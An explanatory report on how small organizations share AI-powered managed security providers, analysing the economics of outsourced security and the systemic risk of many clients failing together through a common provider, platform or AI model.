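# Shared AI-Powered Security Providers and the Risk of Many Small Organizations Failing Together

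## How small organizations came to share AI-powered security providers

A managed provider is an outside company that runs information technology (IT) or security for many clients, usually for a monthly fee. Dentists, law offices, charities and small manufacturers hire one because they have no IT department, or one too small for the job. The business took shape in the 1990s, when companies began managing other firms' servers and networks remotely. Under the older arrangement, clients called a technician when something broke and paid for the repair. A managed provider instead monitors clients' computers continuously and tries to catch faults early. Security has become part of that work, and since about 2025 artificial intelligence (AI) has done a growing share of it.

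One provider may serve hundreds of clients, and it buys its own tools from a few suppliers. As a result, many organizations have shared dependencies, which are providers, tools, credentials or models that they all rely on, knowingly or not. When a shared dependency fails, the organizations that rely on it may all be in trouble on the same day. Risk analysts call this a correlated failure.

### Why a firm of 20 people cannot guard itself as a bank does

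A large bank has a security operations center (SOC), a team that watches for signs of intrusion and responds to them. Intruders work at night and on holidays, so the team has to as well. A week has 168 hours and an employee works about 40 of them, so staffing one position around the clock takes more than four people, even without allowing for sick leave. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), conducted for the training institute SANS, describes a baseline center as having ten full-time staff, and 79% of the centers surveyed run day and night.

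Expel's *How much does it cost to build and operate a 24×7 SOC?* puts the minimum at 8 to 12 analysts, each costing about $98,000 a year or more, plus $500,000 to $1 million or more for technology, for a total of roughly $1.3 million to $2.2 million a year. Expel sells the outsourced alternative, so it has an interest in a high figure, but even half of the lower total would be about $32,000 a year per employee at a 20-person firm.

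The cost is mostly fixed, because someone has to be on duty overnight whether there are 20 computers to watch or 2,000. If one team could look after 1,000 clients, each client's share of the same $1.3 million to $2.2 million would be between $1,300 and $2,200. How many clients a team can look after depends on how many alerts its members must read themselves, and AI changes that number.

Even with enough money, a small organization would struggle to hire a security analyst because skilled people are hard to find. Crowley's respondents, many of them in banking, technology and government, name the lack of skilled staff as their top challenge, and 62% think their employer does too little to keep good staff. A dental practice would have to compete with those employers for an analyst, who would then work alone.

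The Western Australian government runs a security operations center for its public bodies. WA SOC's *Baseline for Security Operations* recommends that an organization with its own security staff start with two dedicated analysts, assuming the central team is also watching. For bodies too small to keep two analysts, it suggests an outside provider, from about A$40,000 a year. That pays for 200 hours, with 120 for sorting incidents at 15 minutes each and 80 for improving detection rules. This is less than four hours a week, so round-the-clock cover at that price has to come from software or from another company that the provider relies on.

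Many small firms use outside security providers. In the British government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, 44% of micro businesses (fewer than ten staff) had one, up from 39% a year earlier. The chief executive of one small business told interviewers that the IT provider "has the final say in control".

### The kinds of managed provider

A managed service provider (MSP) runs everyday IT for many clients, mostly small ones. It sets up laptops, resets passwords, makes backups and often handles security too. A managed security service provider (MSSP) focuses on security, for example by operating firewalls and reporting alerts. Managed detection and response (MDR) is a subscription service that watches clients' systems around the clock and acts on threats.

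A small firm often gets managed detection and response (MDR) through its managed service provider (MSP) and may never deal with the company that monitors its systems. Sophos, a British security company, has 40,000 MDR customers and sells through MSPs and managed security service providers (MSSPs), among other channels (Sophos, 2026). Huntress, an American competitor that focuses on small firms, says it protects more than 285,000 organizations and has more than 11,000 partners.

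WA SOC advises its readers to buy IT management and security from a single provider, since one contract is easier to supervise than two. This is sensible advice for a manager with little time, but it means that the company that ought to notice an intruder is also the company whose accounts an intruder would most like to use.

### One dental practice and the companies behind it

A hypothetical dental practice with 20 staff keeps appointments, X-ray images and patient records on a dozen computers. Its email and documents are in a Microsoft 365 tenant, which is one organization's separate account space within a shared cloud service. Its only IT contract is with a local MSP.

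The MSP has standing access to the practice's systems, meaning permission to enter at any time without asking, because it needs to install updates at night. Its technicians use remote-management software to control and update all clients' computers from one console. The MSP rents this software from a platform vendor, a company that supplies the software MSPs use to serve their clients. Kaseya, for example, sells two well-known remote-management products, Datto RMM and VSA.

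The MSP resells an MDR service for overnight monitoring. The MDR company's software runs partly on a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model that many companies build products on. A cloud company's data center hosts the model, the MDR company's databases and, quite possibly, the platform vendor's console. The dentist therefore depends on at least five companies but chose only the MSP.

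Outsiders can trace some of these links because data-protection law makes companies tell customers which other firms handle their personal data, and many companies publish the names. Security companies that do so include Arctic Wolf (*Subprocessor List*, September 2026), ThreatDown (*List of Current Subprocessors*, July 2026), Sophos and Rapid7. Kaseya publishes a similar list.

| Company | AI suppliers on its list | Stated purpose | Amazon's cloud on the list? |
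|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic Wolf | Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft | AI features and product research, in MDR and other products; AI features in office software | Yes |
| Sophos | Amazon for all products, Microsoft for some | Generative AI | Yes |
| Rapid7 | Anthropic, OpenAI | Customer support, content creation, data analysis | Yes |
| ThreatDown | Amazon | "AI infrastructure" | Yes |
| Kaseya | OpenAI | Autotask, a product for running an MSP's business | Yes, for Datto RMM and VSA among others |

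A second dental practice across town might use a different MSP and still depend on the same supplier. Suppose the first practice's MSP manages its clients' computers with a Kaseya product, and the second's uses one from WatchGuard, a competing security vendor. No company would appear on both practices' invoices, but in a supplier list from early 2025, WatchGuard named Kaseya as the source of the remote-management product behind one of its own offerings. The practices can also share an AI model provider. If one MSP resells Arctic Wolf's service and the other resells Rapid7's, both practices have a supplier that sends some of its work to Anthropic.

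A supplier that appears on two companies' lists is only a possible common cause of failure. Rapid7 says it uses Anthropic's model for support, content and data analysis, so losing the model might slow its help desk without affecting detection. Amazon's cloud has separate regions, and a fault in one need not reach the others. Kaseya's list includes sites in the United States, Ireland, Australia and Canada, and Sophos lets customers choose where their data is stored. The lists also do not show whether a company has a second model ready if the first one stops.

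### What AI does in these services, and what people still approve

AI agents, programs that carry out a task in several steps without a person directing each one, entered commercial security products quickly. Axios' *Security teams embrace agentic AI* (2025) reported in March that Microsoft was about to preview 11 of them and that CrowdStrike, a large security vendor, had added its own the month before. By May 2026, Sophos was publishing results from a full year of use. AI had closed 52% of its MDR cases from start to finish without a human. In the cases that AI was authorized to resolve, a fully automated response came 89 seconds after the case opened. Both figures come from a press release that gives no error rate.

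Huntress' *AI Signal Triage* gives the fullest public description of the steps. It is the company's own account of Athena, its system of more than 40 agents. Suppose someone signs in to the practice manager's email at three in the morning from a country where the practice has no staff.

1. The software opens an investigation and adds any other open alerts that concern the same account and look related.
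2. It checks for signs that an intruder is active at that moment. If it finds them, the case goes to the top of the human analysts' queue within seconds.
3. Otherwise the agents collect evidence. For a suspicious sign-in this includes a comparison with how the rest of the organization normally behaves, and a look at what the account did next.
4. If the agents reach a confident verdict that the sign-in was malicious, the system writes an incident report with instructions for repair and sends it to the customer. No analyst needs to read it first.
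5. If the evidence is thin or the agents disagree, an analyst takes over and makes the decision.

Automatic reports are already routine. Athena sent more than 34,800 in the second quarter of 2026, or about 380 a day, according to Huntress' *Better Security Incident Reports At Machine Speed*.

According to Huntress' *What Our AI SOC Analyst Can Do*, the company's analysts and platform experts write the playbooks (the set steps for each type of alert) and decide how confident Athena must be before it acts. Athena cannot change either. Huntress is less clear about alerts that Athena confidently judges harmless. In that document's summary, the company promises that a human reviews every case before it is closed as benign, but in the body it promises this only for inconclusive cases. Huntress' *Introducing Athena, Our Agentic SOC Analyst* says that the system reaches benign verdicts itself. The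 discrepancy matters because, unlike a false alarm, a real intrusion that the software dismisses prompts no complaint from the client, and the same playbooks are used for all the other clients.

Providers must also decide which responses AI may carry out without a person's approval. One such response is isolating a machine, which means cutting it off from the network so that an intruder cannot move from it to others. If this is done wrongly at a dental practice, it can leave the staff without patient records for a morning. Sophos lets AI respond on its own, under analysts' supervision, in high-volume, well-understood cases, and requires an analyst's judgment first where the stakes are high or the intruder's behavior is new. It does not specify which actions belong in each category. Huntress' *The Problem Isn’t AI Autonomy, It’s Autonomy Without Accountability* argues against quarantining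 computers or blocking users without a human check, and cites payroll and patient care as areas where a mistake would be serious. Both companies are advertising their own policies, so neither document is evidence of which actions should require human approval.

AI appeals to security providers commercially because it helps them serve more clients without a matching increase in staff. Huntress explains that growth in customers and alerts would ordinarily have meant "hiring exponentially more analysts" and charging clients for them. In MSSP Alert's *AI-Led Security Model With Humans Still in the Loop, Arctic Wolf Says* (2026), Dan Schiappa, a president at Arctic Wolf, makes the same case to managed providers, arguing that they can take on more clients if AI agents do more of the sorting, investigating and responding. If AI closes 52% of cases, as in Sophos's figure, people handle the other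 48%, so the same staff could in principle cover about twice as many cases as before. The true gain is probably smaller, since AI takes the easy cases and leaves the slow ones. The number of Sophos's MDR customers grew by 39% in the year.

Providers also save money by using fewer tools. FTI Consulting's *Platforms, AI and Concentration* (2026) predicts that managed providers will standardize on a small number of platforms, and warns of a "one brain" problem if a single model makes the decisions for everyone. It recommends spreading the work over several agents and keeping human approval for riskier actions. But those agents may all be built on one foundation model, so the number of agents alone is a poor measure of how independent their mistakes are.

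Sophos presents uniformity as a benefit. All its MDR customers are on the same operating model, and the company uses what it learns from an attack on one of them to improve the defense of the rest. No dental practice could get this advantage alone. But a bad new rule would also reach 40,000 customers through the same channel as a good one.

### Three ways a shared dependency can fail

If an intruder takes over a shared company or tool, the damage depends on how much power that company or tool has over its clients. A remote-management console can install software on every client's computers, so whoever controls the console nearly controls the clients. In 2021, criminals used Kaseya's software this way to reach up to 1,500 businesses through their managed service providers. A foundation model has no such console, so an intruder there might read data or corrupt the model's verdicts but would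 need further steps to reach a client's computers. This difference shrinks as providers let a model's verdicts trigger the automatic isolation of machines.

A shared security provider can malfunction without anyone intending harm. FTI Consulting gives the example of the faulty update that CrowdStrike sent out in July 2024, which Microsoft estimated hit 8.5 million Windows devices. Everyone noticed that failure at once, but a malfunctioning AI model may overlook a certain kind of intrusion at thousands of clients for weeks before anyone finds out.

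**The supplier withdraws the product.** A vendor may go bankrupt or drop a product, or a government may forbid its sale. The dentist's computers keep working, but with less protection or none, and the harm depends on how long a replacement takes and who tries to break in meanwhile. Heavy use of AI makes this worse. If a provider's model closes 52% of cases and the provider has taken on clients to match, losing the model with no substitute ready would roughly double its analysts' caseload overnight.

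### The question

Sharing a security provider can lower each firm's own risk while raising the risk that many firms fail together, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that 1,000 dental practices guard themselves, and each has a 5% chance of a serious breach each year, independently of the others. About 50 are breached in a typical year, and more than 80 would be extraordinary. Now suppose that they all join one good provider. Each practice's risk of a separate breach falls to 1%, but there is a 0.5% chance each year that the provider fails and every client is breached. The average number of breaches falls to about 15 a year, so each practice would be right to join. But a year in which all 1,000 fail together, which was practically impossible before, can now be expected about once in 200 years.

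Whether that is worthwhile depends on the real values of the 5%, 1% and 0.5% figures. It also depends on whether 1,000 breaches in one week do more harm than 1,000 spread over 20 years, when technicians can repair one practice and then move on to the next.

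## Economic theory: who pays when a shared provider fails

In the example of the 1,000 dental practices, the provider had a fixed 0.5% chance each year of failing and taking every client with it. A real provider can lower that chance by spending on precautions. How much it spends depends partly on how much of its clients' loss it would have to pay for. Economists and computer scientists have studied this problem since about 2000.

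### When the guard does not bear the loss

Anderson and Moore (2006) argue in *The Economics of Information Security* that computer systems are especially likely to fail when one party guards them and another suffers from the failure. In an example that drew early interest to the field, American banks had to refund disputed card transactions unless they could show that the customer was cheating. British banks could generally refuse by insisting that their cash machines were secure, which left the customer with the loss. Yet the British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore attribute this to moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the cost. British bank staff knew that nobody would take complaints seriously, so they grew careless. The two countries' banks also differed in other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at most.

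The broader concept is the externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who made the decision. Anderson and Moore cite the economist Hal Varian's remark in 2000 that a computer owner might well pay $20 to stop a virus from wiping the hard disk, but might not pay it to stop the same computer from joining an attack on Microsoft's website.

Hiring a security provider has both positive and negative externalities. Rowe (2007), in *Will Outsourcing IT Security Lead to a Higher Social Level of Security?*, considers a firm that joins a provider with three other clients. Those clients gain a little because the provider learns from the new client's security problems. Everyone else on the internet gains very slightly because the new client is less likely to spread an intrusion. But attackers may turn to firms with weaker defenses, and the provider becomes a more profitable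 target as it adds clients. Rowe argues conceptually and does not establish whether the benefits outweigh the harms.

### Walls, champions and sums of effort

Who ought to make the effort depends on how separate efforts combine. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, distinguishes three cases, which Anderson and Moore illustrate with a medieval city at war:

- Total effort: in a war of attrition, the sum of all the citizens' efforts decides the outcome.
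- Weakest link: in a siege, each family guards one stretch of the wall, and the city is only as safe as the laziest family's stretch.
- Best shot: if champions settle the dispute by single combat, only the best knight counts.

In Varian's model, each participant weighs the cost of its effort against the benefit it gets if the system does not fail. Under total effort, the participant with the highest ratio of benefit to cost makes all the effort, and the others free-ride, enjoying the protection without contributing. The same happens in the best-shot case. In the weakest-link case, the participant with the lowest ratio sets the level of effort for everyone, because nobody gains from making more effort than the lowest contributor. As more participants with differing costs join, a total-effort system becomes more reliable and a weakest-link system becomes less reliable.

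A shared provider combines these cases. Detecting intruders is close to best shot, since one capable team does it for every client. Rowe uses the total-effort case, which fits the way each client's security problems add to what the provider knows. But the provider's access to its clients is a weakest link. An intruder can reach the dental practice through the practice itself, the MSP or the platform vendor behind the remote-management software, and needs only one of them to be careless.

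When a failure reaches every client at once, security depends mostly on the weakest link, so the party with the least to lose relative to its costs sets the level of security for everyone. That party may well be a supplier. Anderson and Moore observed in 2006 that software vendors had shifted most of the risk onto others.

### Two firms that could protect each other

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) examines when a firm will pay for protection if a careless neighbor can still harm it. Its main example is airline luggage. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 was in a bag from Malta that was transferred between planes in Frankfurt and London, and neither of those airports inspected it.

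In a simple model, two firms exchange files every day. Protection costs each of them *c* a year. An unprotected firm has a chance *p* of a breach that starts in its own systems and costs it *L*. Protection reduces that chance to zero. An unprotected firm also has a chance *q* of passing an intruder to the other firm, which then loses *L* even if it is protected. A firm breached twice still loses only *L*.

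If the neighbor has protection, the firm simply compares the cost of protection with the expected loss, and invests if *c* < *pL*.

If the neighbor has none, investing costs *c* + *qL*, because the danger from next door remains. Not investing costs *pL* + (1 − *p*)*qL*, since a firm that escapes a breach of its own may still get one from its neighbor. The firm therefore invests if

*c* + *qL* < *pL* + (1 − *p*)*qL*.

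Subtracting *qL* from both sides leaves

*c* < *pL* − *pqL* = *pL*(1 − *q*).

The limit is lower than before because, in a fraction *q* of the cases where protection prevents a breach, the organization suffers the same loss anyway through its neighbor.

Let *L* be $100,000, *p* 0.1, *q* 0.2 and *c* $9,000. The firm will pay up to $10,000 if its neighbor invests and up to $8,000 if the neighbor does not. The price, *c*, is between the two. The expected yearly costs are as follows.

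| | Second firm protected | Second firm unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| First firm protected | $9,000 each | First $29,000, second $10,000 |
| First firm unprotected | First $10,000, second $29,000 | $28,000 each |

When both firms have protection, neither drops it, because doing so would raise that firm's cost from $9,000 to $10,000. When neither has it, neither buys it alone, because that would raise the buyer's cost from $28,000 to $29,000. Both outcomes are stable, though each firm pays about three times as much when neither is protected. Persuading one firm to buy protection is enough to escape the worse outcome, because the other then saves $1,000 by buying it too.

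These numbers suit cases like the airlines', in which an intruder can pass through one firm without harming it and damage the next. For computer networks, Kunreuther and Heal assume that *q* is no larger than *p*, since a machine has to catch a virus before it can spread it. If both are 0.1, there are two stable outcomes only when protection costs between $9,000 and $10,000. More neighbors widen the range. In the network version, a firm with *n* − 1 unprotected neighbors invests only if *c* < *pL*(1 − *q*)^(*n* − 1). With ten unprotected neighbors, the limit drops from $10,000 to about $3,500.

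### What a common provider changes

Suppose both firms hand the decision to one provider, which pays for the protection and for any losses. In the first version of the example, protecting both firms costs the provider $18,000, while protecting neither leads to $56,000 in losses, so it protects both. It would still do so if the price rose to almost $28,000 per firm. Economists say that such a provider internalizes the externality, because it pays for the harm one client does to another. Kunreuther and Heal make the same point about a single insurer, which could require both firms to invest and lower both premiums in return.

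In *Managing Interdependent Information Security Risks*, Zhao, Xue and Whinston (2013) compare insurance, risk pooling (an agreement to share one another's losses) and a common managed security provider when each firm's security spending affects the others' risk. Insurance does not correct inefficient spending. Pooling helps when firms spend too much, as they may if one firm's defenses divert attackers to other firms. When one firm's protection also protects others, firms have no incentive to join the pool. A provider serving several firms can take these spillovers into account.

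Yet Zhao and colleagues find that firms will all outsource together only when there are few of them, probably because a firm that does not outsource can free ride on its neighbors' better defenses. In an earlier version of the paper, Zhao, Xue and Whinston (2009) also found that a for-profit provider may choose not to serve every firm, even when it has no competitors. These limits seem inconsistent with Sophos's tens of thousands of customers, but a dental practice that cannot staff a night shift would hire a provider even if its neighbors' security had no effect on its own.

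Gupta and Zhdanov (2012), in *Growth and Sustainability of Managed Security Services Networks*, set out to explain how such large groups form. They assume a single provider and identical clients that care only about average costs and benefits, share the risk equally and join one at a time. The provider may turn a newcomer away but never expels a client. The expected damage to a network of *N* clients is

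*D*(*N*) = *P*a(*N*) × *P*s(*N*) × *N*,

where *P*a is the chance that an attack takes place and *P*s the chance that it succeeds. *P*a rises with size because a large network attracts attention. *P*s falls because the provider learns from every client. To take invented figures, a firm on its own might have a 20% chance of an attack that succeeds half the time, which makes a 10% chance of damage. In a network of 100, the chance of an attack might be 80% and the chance of success 5%, which makes 4%. Each client is better off, but an attack that gets through now damages 100 firms.

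Gupta and Zhdanov also assume that each new client adds less value to the network than the last, and more to the cost of protecting it. The network therefore has a minimum size, below which joining is not worthwhile, and a size beyond which it is not worth growing further. Somebody has to bear the losses until the network reaches the minimum. A for-profit owner can do so, even by charging nothing at first, and its network ends up at least as large as one that the clients own jointly. This is consistent with a market in which most providers are for-profit companies.

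In a simulation using network traffic from a 1999 data-mining contest, *P*a rose and *P*s fell as size increased, as assumed. This gives some support to the learning effect but does not show how often providers themselves fail. If AI lets the same staff handle more cases, the cost of protection rises more slowly with each new client, and the best size in this model goes up.

A provider's growth may still leave its clients worse off. Hui, Hui and Yue (2012), in *Information Security Outsourcing with System Interdependency and Mandatory Security Requirement*, assume that clients of the same provider become exposed to one another's risks, and that an authority sets a minimum level of security. The provider then makes more effort but also takes on more clients, so more firms get its protection and each is exposed to problems from a larger group. If the required level is high, society as a whole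 loses, and making compliance verifiable may increase the loss. They therefore doubt that managed security services should be certified or audited. Their warning depends on how easily problems spread between clients, so it should carry less weight for a provider that keeps its clients' systems well separated.

### A thousand clients and a liability cap

A provider has a financial reason to prevent its clients' losses only to the extent that it bears them. For example, a hypothetical MSP has 1,000 clients, who each pay $6,000 a year, a fee that includes cleanup after a breach. A liability cap in the contract limits the MSP's total cost for any client, including cleanup, to one year's fee.

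In an ordinary year, 20 clients suffer a breach, and each breach spreads by email to one other client. The MSP's technicians spend $5,000 worth of time on each of the 40 cleanups. A filter on outgoing email would stop the spread and cost $80 per client, or $80,000 in all. An individual client has little reason to buy the filter, because it protects other clients. The MSP buys it because 20 fewer cleanups save it $100,000.

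There is also a 1% chance each year that an intruder takes over the MSP's remote-management console and reaches all 1,000 clients. Each would lose $100,000, or $100 million in total. Precautions costing $200,000 a year would cut the chance to 0.5%, reducing the clients' expected loss by $500,000 a year (0.5% of $100 million). But the MSP would owe at most $6 million after such a failure, so the precautions would save it at most 0.5% of that, or $30,000 a year. It therefore has no financial reason to buy them, even though they would save its clients $300,000 a year more than they cost.

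Removing the cap would have a limited effect. If the company is worth $15 million, its owners cannot lose more than that, whatever the contract says, so the precautions are worth at most $75,000 a year to them. The same limit applies to concern for reputation, because losing every client would cost the owners no more than the value of the company. The owners would need $40 million at stake for the precautions to pay for themselves.

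An insurer could in principle supply the missing money and insist on the precautions. But insurers are reluctant to cover risks that strike many customers at once. Anderson and Moore thought it unlikely that even Microsoft could buy cover if the law made vendors liable for software risks.

### Contracts when neither side sees the other's effort

A common principle in law and economics is to put the cost of an accident on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. When an attacker takes over the console, that is plainly the MSP or its platform vendor, since the dentist cannot protect either company's systems. In other breaches, the client's own precautions also matter, and full compensation gives the client less reason to take them.

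Varian shows that this does no harm in the simplest total-effort case, where the party that can do the work more cheaply should do all of it anyway. It fails in the weakest-link case, because both parties need to make an effort. For that case he recommends a negligence rule, under which a court sets a standard of care and only a party that fell short of it pays.

A client's inaction can contribute to the harm from a breach. The security company FireEye warned the American retailer Target of a breach and Target failed to act, according to a research summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, HKUST (2021). The breach compromised the information of more than 100 million customers and cost Target $148 million. Hui, Ke and colleagues (2019), in *Bilateral Liability-Based Contracts in Information Security Outsourcing*, treat protection as the joint work of provider and client,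 and design contracts that use the idea of negligence. Lee, Geng and Raghunathan (2013), in *Contracting Information Security in the Presence of Double Moral Hazard*, assume that each side can hide how little it does. They find that a contract covering several clients together can get the right effort from both sides, but the usual arrangement, a refund agreed between one provider and one client, cannot.

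*Outsourcing Information Security* (Cezar, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, 2014) assumes that neither the client nor the provider sees every breach, and that detecting breaches takes separate effort from preventing them. Firms usually buy both services from the same provider, which then has a strong incentive to put less effort into detection, presumably because every breach it finds reflects badly on its own prevention. Hiring two providers reduces that problem, but it creates other conflicts of interest between the companies and loses the advantage of doing both jobs together, so the result may be worse. The paper proposes a new contract that improves on both arrangements. On this analysis, if a small client follows WA SOC's advice to use a single provider, some of its breaches may go unreported as a result.

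### Buyers who cannot judge quality

In the example of the 1,000 clients, the precautions cost $200 per client and save each client $500 on average. All 1,000 should be willing to pay, but only if they can tell an MSP that takes the precautions from one that only advertises them.

Anderson and Moore compare the software market to the used-car market that the economist George Akerlof described. Half the cars in a town are worth $2,000 and half $1,000, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers offer $1,500, the owners of good cars refuse to sell, and soon only bad cars are on sale, for about $1,000. An MSP that spends the extra $200 is like the owner of a good car, because a competitor's offer looks the same and costs less.

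Experience corrects such mistakes very slowly when disasters are rare. A provider with a 1% yearly chance of total failure has a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one, and a provider with half that risk has a 95% chance. A client therefore learns almost nothing about a provider's risk from ten years without a failure.

In *A Game Theoretic Economics Framework to understanding the Information Security outsourcing Market*, Ding and Yurcik propose keeping providers honest by paying them according to their performance in each period. That might work for response times or everyday breaches, but when a failure is expected once a century, there is almost never any performance to reward or punish.

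Clients may not know what they need. Ke, Hui and Yue (2013), in *Information security as a credence good*, compare security to services such as car repair, where the seller also diagnoses the buyer's problem. Clients lack the expertise to assess how exposed their systems are, so a provider can misstate the danger for profit.

Certificates fill part of the gap, but *Fortress and Gatekeeper* (Chen and Anwar, 2026) points out that a certificate describes a company's controls at a single moment, and a questionnaire records what the supplier reports about itself. The paper examines a November 2025 incident in which an intruder exported data about OpenAI's customers from the systems of Mixpanel, an analytics company OpenAI had hired. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and tightened its requirements for other suppliers. A dental practice cannot put comparable pressure on its MSP's platform vendor, and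 may not know the vendor's name.

### What the models leave out

Kunreuther and Heal treat *p* and *q* as fixed numbers. In Gupta and Zhdanov's model, the chance of an attack depends on the network's size, but no attacker chooses a target. *Managing Security Outsourcing in the Presence of Strategic Hackers* models a hacker who chooses targets. The hacker gives up on less valuable information, so the provider does not have to protect everything.

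Varian sketches a contest between attacker and defender that depends on each side's ratio of cost to benefit. The attacker gives up if the defender's ratio is lower, but if the attacker's is lower, the attacker keeps trying even against the defender's greatest effort. A console that controls 1,000 clients is worth far more to an attacker than one practice's computers, and a liability cap keeps the provider's stake small. Both make it more likely that the attacker will keep trying.

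The models are also based on average losses. In Gupta and Zhdanov's model, clients treat one failure that hits 1,000 firms as no worse than 1,000 separate failures with the same expected cost. This leaves out any extra harm from firms failing at the same time and any benefit from diversification (spreading clients across different systems).

Platform vendors and AI companies are also missing. A provider can account for spillovers among its own clients, but two competing MSPs may rent the same remote-management software, and neither has a reason to consider the harm a failure of that software would cause the other's clients.

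In Gupta and Zhdanov's model, clients can only join the network or provide their own security. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* instead lets each participant divide its money between protection, which helps everyone, and self-insurance, which reduces only its own loss. For a dental practice, self-insurance could be a backup that the MSP cannot delete. A backup that cut the practice's loss from $100,000 to $40,000 would do so whether the practice, the MSP or the vendor had been careless. The practice could also restore a few files to check the backup's quality for itself.

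Finally, *L* includes only the firm's loss, but a dental practice's patients also lose when it cannot open or when someone copies their records. If those losses came to another $50,000 per practice, the MSP's precautions would be worth $750,000 a year instead of $500,000. Even an MSP that paid for all its clients' losses would have no financial reason to count the extra $250,000.

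## Theory of systemic risk: how many fail at once

A security arrangement that has few breaches on average can still, on rare occasions, fail all its users on the same day. Economists who study banking call this systemic risk, the risk that a whole system stops working and not only some of its members. Much of their work on it followed the 2008 financial crisis. Only part of that work applies to dental practices and their security providers, mainly because dental practices do not lend to one another as banks do.

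### How a loss travels between banks

When a bank fails, the banks that lent to it lose money and may fail too. In 2000, the economists Franklin Allen and Douglas Gale argued that a dense network of loans makes banks safer, because more creditors share each loss. Others thought that each extra loan gave losses another way to spread. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, showed that a dense network makes banks safer when losses are small but spreads the damage when losses are large.

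In their model, every bank owes money to other banks and to outsiders, such as depositors and employees, whom it must pay first. A bank that takes in *a* and owes outsiders *v* has a cushion of *a* − *v*. A loss counts as large if it exceeds the combined cushion of all *n* banks, *n*(*a* − *v*).

Suppose ten banks can each absorb $1 million in losses before failing, and owe one another enough for losses to pass between them. One bank loses $4.5 million. If the banks form a ring, with each owing money to just one other, the first bank absorbs $1 million and passes the remaining $3.5 million to its creditor. The creditor also fails and passes on $2.5 million. Four banks fail before a fifth absorbs the last $500,000. If each bank instead owes equal amounts to all nine others, those nine lose about $390,000 each and only the first bank fails.

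A loss of $12 million reverses this result. In the dense network, the nine other banks lose about $1.2 million each, which is more than their cushions, so all ten banks fail. If the banks had formed two separate groups of five, only one group would have failed. The total loss would have been the same, but the first bank's depositors and other outsiders would have borne $7 million of it instead of $2 million.

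A managed provider offers its clients a similar cushion in its technicians' time. The whole team can help if 5 of its 1,000 clients are in trouble, but it is far too small to help all 1,000 at once, and the clients have nobody else who knows their systems.

But the damage spreads differently, because a loan loss gets smaller for each bank as more banks share it, whereas a harmful software update does as much damage to the thousandth client as to the first. Some shocks in banking also don't fade. *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems*, a 2011 paper by Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England and the ecologist Robert May, compares banks to species in a food web. In their account, losses on loans weaken at each step, but the effect of a hurried asset sale gets stronger, because the price falls for every bank that holds the same assets and each new failure lowers it further. A provider's failure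 is closer to a hurried sale, because the damage depends on how many clients have the same software.

### Safer for each bank, riskier for all

Haldane and May use a very simple model to show how banks can become safer one by one while the system becomes more dangerous. There are *N* banks and *N* unrelated kinds of asset. Each asset has a small chance *ε* of falling so far that a bank holding nothing else would fail. If each bank holds a different asset, each fails with probability *ε*, and all fail together with probability *ε*^*N*. If every bank holds an equal share of every asset, they all fail or survive together, and the chance of failure is

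(*Nε*)^*N* / *N*!

With two banks and *ε* at 1%, sharing the assets cuts each bank's risk of failure from 1% to 0.02% but doubles the chance that both fail, from 0.01% to 0.02%. With five banks, sharing makes it 26 times as likely that all five fail, although this is still extremely rare.

The model shows the direction of the effect but not whether it is worth worrying about. In the two-bank case, spreading the assets prevents so many single failures that it is the better choice unless losing both banks is nearly 200 times as bad as losing one. A regulator might well consider it that bad if the two banks held everyone's money.

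Haldane and May connect this insight with then-unpublished work by Beale and colleagues. They think something similar happened before 2008, when banks bought the same kinds of assets and measured their risks with the same models. They offer as tentative evidence that the five largest banks had become more concentrated and got into serious trouble, while the top hedge funds were less concentrated and did better. Banks and hedge funds differ in many other ways, so the comparison proves little.

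Banks were well diversified, in that each spread its own risk, but they had too little diversity because they were too similar to one another.

A dental practice cannot diversify its security the way a bank diversifies its assets. If it gave ten providers standing access, an intruder would need to get through only one of them. With a 0.5% yearly chance of failure at each provider, the practice would have a 4.9% yearly chance of a breach through at least one. If all 1,000 practices hired the same ten providers, a failure at any one provider would reach every practice, and this would happen about once in 20 years.

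Monitoring is different because a second team can catch what the first one misses. If each team overlooks 10% of intrusions, and they err independently, only 1% get past both. If both rely on the same AI model, they may overlook nearly the same 10%. In *OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance*, Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2011) similarly argue that combining several operating systems improves security only to the extent that they fail differently. Researchers have begun to measure how often AI models make the same mistakes.

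The 1,000 practices could diversify by choosing different providers. But no single practice has a reason to choose a provider for the sake of diversity, because differing from its neighbors makes it no safer unless their problems also affect it.

### One provider, ten providers and one AI model

In the earlier example, the 1,000 practices average about 50 breaches a year if they guard themselves (a 5% chance each) and about 15 if they share a provider (a 1% chance each, plus a 0.5% chance that all fail together).

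Now suppose that ten equally good providers serve 100 practices each and fail independently. The average is still 15, but one provider's failure harms 100 practices instead of 1,000. The chance that at least one provider fails in a given year rises from 0.5% to 4.9% (1 − 0.995^10). Provider failures would make the news about once in 20 years instead of once in 200, so the safer arrangement would look more dangerous. Two or more providers would fail in the same year only about once in 900 years.

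This improvement depends on the ten providers failing independently. If they all build on one AI model, and that model causes every provider failure in the example, ten providers are no safer than one. Even if the model causes only a fifth of each provider's risk, all 1,000 practices fail together about once in 1,000 years, which would be practically impossible if the providers failed independently.

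| Arrangement | Average breaches a year | Chance that some provider fails | Chance that all 1,000 fail together | Average breaches in the worst 1% of years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each practice on its own | 50 | None to fail | Practically zero | 68 |
| One provider | 15 | 0.5% | 0.5% | About 510 |
| Ten independent providers | 15 | 4.9% | Practically zero | About 120 |
| Ten providers, shared model causes a fifth of the risk | 15 | 4.0% | 0.1% | About 210 |
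| Ten providers, shared model causes all of the risk | 15 | 0.5% | 0.5% | About 510 |

The last column shows the expected shortfall, a common measure of tail risk (the risk of rare but very large losses), which an average can hide. It is lowest when the practices guard themselves, although they then have more than three times as many breaches on average.

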